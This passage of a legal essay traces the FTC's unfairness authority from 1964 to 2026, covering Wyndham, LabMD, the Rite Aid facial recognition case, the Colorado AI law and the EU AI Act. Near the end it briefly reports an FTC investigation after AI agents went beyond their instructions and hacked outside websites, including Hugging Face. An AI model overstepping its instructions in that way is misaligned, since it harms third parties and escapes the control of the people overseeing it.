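The FTC used to have more discretion to decide what was unfair. In 1964 it listed three factors that could make a practice unfair: whether it offended public policy, whether it was "immoral, unethical, oppressive, or unscrupulous", and whether it caused substantial injury. The Supreme Court cited the list with apparent approval in 1972, and the FTC became much more ambitious. Herrine recounts in *Unfairness, Reconstructed* (2025) that the FTC was working on 17 sets of rules by 1978, when it proposed to ban all television advertising aimed at children under eight and some advertising of sugary food to older children.

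Advertisers and other businesses were furious, and critics accused the commissioners of imposing their own opinions. At one point Congress withheld the agency's funding, and it had to close for several days. In response to this pressure, the FTC's 1980 statement made consumer injury the main test and dropped unethical conduct as a separate ground. Public policy alone could still occasionally decide a case. For example, the FTC had stopped a mail-order firm from suing customers in courts unreasonably hard for them to reach, by analogy with the constitutional right to due process. In 1994, Congress wrote the three conditions into the Act and barred the FTC from using policy as a primary basis for finding a practice unfair.

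This history counts both for and against Hirsch's claim of political legitimacy. Congress created the power, reconsidered it after a bitter fight and kept it in a narrower form, which gives it a stronger democratic basis than most privacy law proposals have. But Herrine notes that Congress had itself encouraged the FTC to regulate children's advertising, and this did not protect the agency once powerful industries objected. A serious attempt to restrict credit scoring would probably meet similar opposition.

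After 1994 the FTC relied mostly on deception charges. MacCarthy reports that the agency told Congress in 1998 and 2000 that it generally lacked authority to make companies adopt policies on how they handle information. By 2005, however, it was charging companies with unfairness for careless data security. All of them settled until the hotel company Wyndham fought the charge.

### Wyndham and the courts

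The FTC alleged that hackers had broken into Wyndham's systems three times using similar techniques and reached customers' payment card details. It also alleged that the company had not taken proper steps after the first two breaches. Wyndham asked the court to dismiss the unfairness claim. It argued that data security was outside the FTC's power, just as the Supreme Court had ruled in 2000 that tobacco was outside the power of the Food and Drug Administration. It also argued that the FTC had to publish rules before it could punish anyone for breaking them.

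A federal district court in New Jersey rejected both arguments in April 2014. Congress had passed tobacco laws that conflicted with the drug agency's plans, and the agency had repeatedly denied having authority over tobacco. The court found no comparable conflict or denial over data security. It also held that an agency may develop its policy case by case, especially when the facts change quickly. Hirsch argued that the same reasoning would let the FTC act against unfair profiling if the Third Circuit agreed on appeal. In August 2015, the Third Circuit upheld the FTC's authority over data security. It held that Wyndham was entitled only to fair notice that the Act could cover its conduct, not to detailed guidance from the FTC.

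The ruling helps Hirsch, but Wyndham was an easier case than the lender. A hotel that leaves card numbers exposed saves money on security but benefits almost no one else, whereas a lender that turns away risky borrowers can make credit cheaper for others. The FTC's statements of 1998 and 2000 also count against Hirsch's claim that it had never clearly disclaimed authority in this area. But the FTC didn't disclaim it completely, since it added in the 1998 report that some information practices could be unfair whatever policy a company had adopted.

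Hirsch admits that case-by-case rulings leave businesses unsure what the FTC will consider unfair, but thinks the flexibility is worth it in a field that nobody yet fully understands. Another problem is that most companies settle. If the FTC wins a contested order against one company, the Act lets it seek fines from others that knowingly do the same thing, but a settlement doesn't allow this. The Act also generally provides no fine for a first offence, so a lender might reasonably decide to keep using its profile until the FTC noticed.

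The courts have also become less accommodating to the FTC. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), the Eleventh Circuit threw out an order requiring a medical laboratory to maintain a reasonable security programme, because the order was too vague to enforce. The court also said the FTC must base its standards of unfairness on the Constitution, statutes or the common law. That makes Hirsch's list of established policies more important, although the Act still prevents the FTC from relying mainly on policy.

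The broadest legal objection is that courts won't let an agency decide who deserves credit in a data-driven economy. Wyndham's tobacco argument was an early version of this objection, and the Supreme Court has since strengthened it. The Court ruled in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) that agencies need clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of vast economic and political significance, and in 2024 it told courts to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

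The FTC's best reply is that Congress made Section 5 broad on purpose, after concluding in 1914 that listing every unfair practice would be "an endless task". An order against one lender, based on that lender's own figures, also looks much less like a vast economic decision than a national rule against health predictions does. So the case-by-case approach may be the safest in court, though it gives businesses less guidance and people less protection.

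### How much the FTC can reach

Hirsch is partly right that the FTC's unfairness authority is comprehensive, since it can address more than biased lending. The FTC's 1980 statement gives the example of sellers promoting fraudulent cures to seriously ill cancer patients, which is very close to offering a predatory loan to someone with undiagnosed dementia. Procedural unfairness is harder to bring under this authority, because the mail-order case relied on public policy in a way that Congress has since restricted.

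The Act also exempts banks, savings and loan institutions, federal credit unions and airlines, among others, so if the diabetes lender is a bank, the FTC can't regulate it. The lender might still face a regulator, because the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has similar powers over banks and, as Herrine points out, most states have their own laws against unfair or deceptive practices. But protection would then depend on several agencies agreeing about what is unfair. The test also protects "consumers", an awkward term for someone an algorithm has rejected for a job.

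The FTC could bring its first case against a non-bank lender now, without a new statute. But Congress would have to pass a law to give the FTC power over banks or to let it fine first offenders more generally.

### Herrine's defence of a broader reading

Many lawyers would say that the unfairness test is too narrow for what Hirsch wants, because its purpose is to help shoppers make informed choices. Herrine argues that this is only one interpretation, which officials adopted under President Reagan. They believed that informed shoppers discipline companies by taking their business elsewhere, so a regulator should mostly make sure that people have accurate information. Timothy Muris, who later chaired the FTC, said of this period that his side won.

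Herrine would instead have regulators prevent companies from dominating consumers. Regulators would use surveys and other evidence to learn what people are trying to achieve in a market and what stands in their way, and would give priority to those with the fewest options. They would not measure every interest by what people will pay to protect it, since that favours the rich. Herrine also sees no good reason to exclude evidence of genuine distress from the definition of injury. Under this approach, the diabetes lender would find it much harder to justify refusing people who have nowhere else to borrow on the grounds that doing so saves everyone else $8.

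This supplies much of what Hirsch's account of the weighing lacks, and it is compatible with the Act, which doesn't specify how to value an injury. It also gives officials more of the discretion that caused the trouble in the 1970s. Herrine replies that they must still produce evidence of injury, show that stepping in won't make things worse, and answer to Congress and the courts. Herrine adds that doing too little causes harm too, as the 2007 financial crisis showed. These are good reasons not to fear the broader reading, but they don't make it secure. The Act permits the FTC to give extra weight to vulnerable borrowers but doesn't require it to, so new commissioners could look at the same lender and figures and decide that the refusals are fair.

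## Unfairness law applied to AI since 2020

After Hirsch's article appeared, Democrats took control of the FTC in 2021 and Republicans regained it in 2025, while the wording of the unfairness test stayed the same. The period therefore gives some idea of what the test can do about AI and how much the results depend on who applies it.

### A rule that never came

In August 2022 the FTC asked the public whether it should write rules on "commercial surveillance". Much of its notice, *Trade Regulation Rule on Commercial Surveillance and Data Security* (2022), resembles Hirsch's arguments. The commissioners doubted that the permissions people give are always meaningful, and wrote that "individual consumer consent may be irrelevant" when the practices are this widespread. They also noted that automated systems can produce worse outcomes for protected groups even when they consider only unprotected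 traits. One example was lenders that consider education, which might disadvantage people who attended historically Black colleges.

The FTC asked several questions about automated decisions, including how common algorithmic errors are, whether companies should have to take specific steps to prevent them, and whether new rules should limit systems that discriminate, whatever data they use. It also asked about groups that discrimination law doesn't currently protect, which could include people with a predicted illness. A rule would have allowed the FTC to seek fines the first time a company knowingly broke it.

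The FTC never proposed a rule. Angel concludes in *From Privacy to the Data Economy* that the effort "appears to be defunct". That left the FTC to proceed case by case, as Hirsch had expected.

### Rite Aid's watchlist

The FTC's case against Rite Aid comes closest to Hirsch's proposal. The pharmacy chain used facial recognition in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020. According to the complaint (FTC, 2023), it built a database of at least tens of thousands of "persons of interest", mainly people it suspected of crimes in its shops. Many of the pictures were poor, and the company trained security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible". Cameras then compared shoppers' faces with the database. If a match had a high enough confidence score, the system sent an alert to employees' phones with an instruction. For most people in the database, the instruction was to approach them,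 ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused. The alerts generally left out the score, so employees could not tell a strong match from one that had barely passed.

Many of the matches were clearly wrong. One entry set off more than 900 alerts in five days, in over 130 shops across the country. Another, from a shop in the Bronx, produced more than 1,000 alerts, over 99% of them in or near Los Angeles. Employees searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. They also called the police about a Black woman after the system matched her to a picture of someone they described as "a white lady with blonde hair".

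The FTC had to plead all three conditions of the unfairness test. For substantial injury, it alleged that employees had followed people, searched them, accused them in front of their families and stopped them from buying medicine. It also alleged humiliation and distress, which rarely make a practice unfair by themselves, but it had plenty of more tangible harm to allege as well.

The FTC barely argued that shoppers could not reasonably avoid the injury. It hardly needed to, since Rite Aid had not told shoppers about the system and had instructed employees not to reveal it.

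The FTC asserted in a single sentence that benefits to consumers or competition did not outweigh the harms, and it did not estimate how much theft the system prevented. This was enough for a complaint, partly because the FTC did not object to facial recognition as such. It charged Rite Aid with failing to take reasonable steps against false matches, such as testing the software, rejecting blurry pictures and training employees properly. Skipping these steps had no obvious benefit for shoppers. Rite Aid had not even asked its first supplier for test results, though the supplier disclaimed all responsibility for misidentification in its contract.

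That makes Rite Aid more like Wyndham, the hotel company with careless data security, than like the diabetes lender. In the invented example, better testing might keep the lender from flagging some of the 900 healthy people. It would not help the 600 people whom the lender flags correctly, and the FTC's complaint does not indicate how the agency would weigh denying them loans against cheaper credit for others.

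The FTC also alleged that Black, Asian, Latino and women shoppers were especially likely to be harmed by the errors. About 80% of Rite Aid's shops were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the shops with facial recognition were in areas where they were not. Alerts were also more likely to have low confidence scores in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group. Low scores are only indirect evidence of false matches, but better evidence would have been hard to get because employees recorded no outcome for about two-thirds of alerts during part of the period.

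Rite Aid settled in December 2023 and agreed not to use facial recognition for security or surveillance for five years. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, reported that the company would need a monitoring programme to use such systems for certain purposes later. It would also have to stop using them if it could not control the risks, according to Fox Business' *FTC bans Rite Aid's use of AI facial recognition*. This is social protection in Hirsch's sense, because the ban would have applied even if Rite Aid had put up a sign and every shopper had consented.

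But Rite Aid had little reason to contest the case. It had filed for bankruptcy two months earlier, it was already under a 2010 FTC order about data security, and it had stopped using facial recognition in 2020. Because it settled, no court decided whether its conduct met the unfairness test. A richer company whose business depended on the technology might have gone to court and won.

### Two accounts of the FTC's turn

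Khan and colleagues present cases like this as part of a deliberate move under President Biden away from notice and choice. They list limits on excessive data collection, firm restrictions on sharing sensitive data, and action against "dark patterns", designs that trick people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. They call this work a "durable blueprint" and say it has some support from both parties. They were describing their own record, since Khan led the agency, Levine ran its consumer protection bureau, and Nguyen was its chief technologist.

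Angel provides a useful check on that account, based on 112 documents that the FTC published between May 2018 and January 2025, including speeches, dissents, testimony and guidance. Angel dates the start of the change to 2019, before Khan arrived, and gives much of the credit to Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner. Official documents can show when commissioners' thinking changed, though they are weaker evidence of what companies did in response.

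This timing also makes it unlikely that Hirsch's 2020 article started the change. Angel points instead to Slaughter's arguments inside the agency and to public disillusionment with consent. Angel also emphasizes unfairness less than Khan and colleagues do, and focuses more on the FTC's growing concern with corporate power, including its use of competition law to protect privacy. So the FTC moved in the direction Hirsch recommended, but partly for other reasons and with other tools.

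### What happened after January 2025

President Trump fired Slaughter in March 2025. The new chair, Andrew Ferguson, had already dissented from the FTC's settlement with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake customer reviews. Zweifel-Keegan recounts in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that Ferguson argued unfairness requires proof of substantial, unavoidable injury. Ferguson thought it was a mistake to penalise the maker of a general-purpose tool because customers might misuse it. By the end of 2025 the FTC had cancelled the Rytr order.

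Ferguson had a point about Rytr, because the ability to write a fake review doesn't by itself injure anyone. But the Act also covers practices that are likely to cause injury, so the FTC can act before anyone is injured. Ferguson's approach would probably not have protected Rite Aid, whose employees logged thousands of false matches, but it would make it much harder to bring a case about an inference that nobody has yet used against the person it describes.

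In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. An executive order had told the agency to say how Section 5 applies when developers alter a model's outputs because of state law (Inside Privacy, 2026). The draft singles out Colorado's AI law. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2026), the FTC worries that companies may make their systems less accurate to avoid liability for outcomes that are worse for one group than another. The draft concludes that federal law overrides such state laws to the extent that they conflict.

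If the diabetes profile flagged mostly one ethnic group and a state made the lender drop some of its most accurate predictors, the state might be the one breaking the rules under the FTC's reasoning. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, objected that the proposal exceeds the agency's authority and that the FTC cannot override state AI laws that Congress has left in place. The objection seems strong. If courts want clear permission from Congress before an agency restricts a large industry, they should presumably also want it before an agency overrides state laws. The FTC took comments until July 31 and does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December.

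On September 30, however, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others after companies disclosed that their AI agents had gone beyond instructions and hacked outside websites, as reported in Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). The investigation covers possible unfair as well as deceptive practices, according to the ABC News reporting summarised in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026). In October the FTC sent demands, each more than 50 pages long, for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to the Axios report described in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026).

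This is less of a reversal for Ferguson than it looks, because a hacked website is a demonstrated harm. It is also only an investigation, and it concerns what AI agents did rather than what companies infer about people.

Within four years, the FTC went from asking whether it should restrict discriminatory algorithms to proposing to declare a state law against them partly invalid. Hirsch was right that the agency could act without waiting for Congress, but it can also stop or change direction the same way. A company deciding whether to build something like the diabetes profile has to guess who will be running the FTC in a few years, and it may reasonably decide to take the risk.

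### Limits written into legislation

Colorado's legislature tried to set the limits itself with its 2024 AI Act, which gave companies a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination in important decisions, including those about credit. On May 14, 2026, before the act had taken effect, the governor signed a law replacing it. The new law drops that duty and the requirements to assess a system's impact (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). Levi and Ghaemmaghami's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) describes the change as a move from substantive obligations to transparency. The FTC was objecting to the 2024 act by July, after Colorado had repealed it.

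The replacement gives people information and certain rights when automated tools "materially influence" a decision about them. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). A lender would have to disclose more about its profile, but would no longer have a special duty to check it for bias. Ordinary discrimination law would still apply.

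Colorado's experience suggests that legislation is not always more durable than an agency's discretion. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the repeal to fears of overregulation, which the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws reflected. Still, opponents of the Colorado law had to persuade a legislature to vote publicly for the change, while the FTC needed only its own decision to end the Rytr order.

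The European Union's AI Act has held up better so far, at least in its outright bans, which have applied since February 2025. They prohibit a short list of practices even when people have consented. Companies may not use AI to exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or poverty in ways that distort people's behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm. This would probably cover the firm that offers a predatory loan to someone with undiagnosed dementia. The Act also bans building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping online photos, as Clearview AI did. Fines can reach 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

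The diabetes lender is a harder case under European law too. The Act classes credit scoring as high-risk, so companies may do it if they manage the risks and provide human oversight. In May 2026, EU institutions agreed to delay parts of the Act, including these duties. The ban on social scoring might apply, since it forbids treating people badly in one setting because of their behaviour in an unrelated one. But someone would have to decide whether grocery purchases are unrelated to credit when they help predict default, and contextual integrity leaves much the same question open.

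European data protection law doesn't settle the matter either, because it has the gap for anonymised data that Mühlhoff pointed out. A hospital could remove the names from its diabetics' records, use the records to build a model for preventive care and later sell the model to a lender, and much of this might fall outside the law. The law applies again when the lender enters an applicant's purchases, but by then the model already contains the knowledge that harms her.

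Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier would require anyone who trains a model to state its purpose, and would forbid other uses. This addresses the hospital's model. But it would not stop a lender from training its own model for the declared purpose of refusing credit, so regulators would still need a list of unacceptable purposes, or a test like unfairness for identifying them.

### Which AI harms the test can reach

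The unfairness test works best against manipulation that costs people money. Manipulation succeeds by keeping people from protecting themselves, so evidence of it is also evidence that they could not reasonably avoid the injury. The test would be much harder to apply to manipulation that wastes only people's time or changes how they vote. The FTC has remained interested in manipulation since the change of administration. In September 2025 it demanded information from seven companies about how their companion chatbots affect children.

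The FTC's authority to treat biased decisions as unfair is less certain than Rite Aid suggests. The FTC described racial disparities at length in that case, but its facial recognition charge was about false matches, and it treated bias as something that made the injury worse. In 2023 a federal court in Texas ruled that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau could not treat discrimination as an unfair practice without clearer authority from Congress. The decision doesn't bind the FTC, but the Bureau's test for unfairness is almost identical to the FTC's. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act would be a safer basis for a race or sex discrimination case against a lender.

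Unfairness law is poorly suited to decisions that companies don't explain. Rite Aid's secrecy helped to show that shoppers could not avoid the harm, but the FTC did not charge the secrecy as a wrong in itself. If a lender has a sound reason for refusing someone but won't reveal it, it is hard to identify a substantial injury that an explanation would have prevented. Colorado's new law, despite what it gives up, is more useful for unexplained decisions.

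Small harms to many people can in principle count under unfairness law, but the FTC has to find them first. Shoppers complained about Rite Aid because they knew they had been publicly accused of theft. If the diabetes lender charged flagged borrowers about $47 more, as in the invented figures, instead of refusing them, few would ever suspect it. Only an agency that routinely inspected lenders' models would probably notice, and the FTC mostly investigates companies one at a time.

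The test is weakest for people who are not consumers. The FTC said in its 2022 notice that it would count workers as consumers, but it never made a rule saying so. The hacking cases raise the same difficulty, because one of the victims was Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and the FTC would have to identify an injury to consumers as well as to the company. People whose records helped train a harmful model but who lost nothing themselves have no claim under the test.

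### Hirsch on companies that regulate themselves

Since 2020 Hirsch, who directs Ohio State's Program on Data and Governance, has also studied what companies do voluntarily. The 2024 book *Business Data Ethics* is about what he and his co-authors call data ethics management, meaning the committees, procedures, training and benchmarks a company needs to turn broad principles into decisions about particular products. Companies told the researchers that they did this work to protect their reputations and to get ahead of future regulation, among other reasons.

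This puts the company back in charge of judging its own conduct, but it is more plausibly a supplement to social protection than a retreat from it. An agency as small as the FTC cannot examine every model, and a company that tests for errors and bias before launch may prevent harms that no regulator would have found. Rite Aid would have avoided most of its trouble with a competent internal review. Public standards also depend on people inside companies who know how to apply them.

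But both of those motives depend on outside pressure. Companies have less reason to get ahead of regulation when the regulator is cancelling orders, and a concern for reputation can lead them to consider the wrong risks. When Rite Aid's staff argued internally for expanding facial recognition, their presentation listed only one risk, "[m]edia attention and customer acceptance". The FTC alleged that the company gave up the system only after learning that the press was about to write about it.
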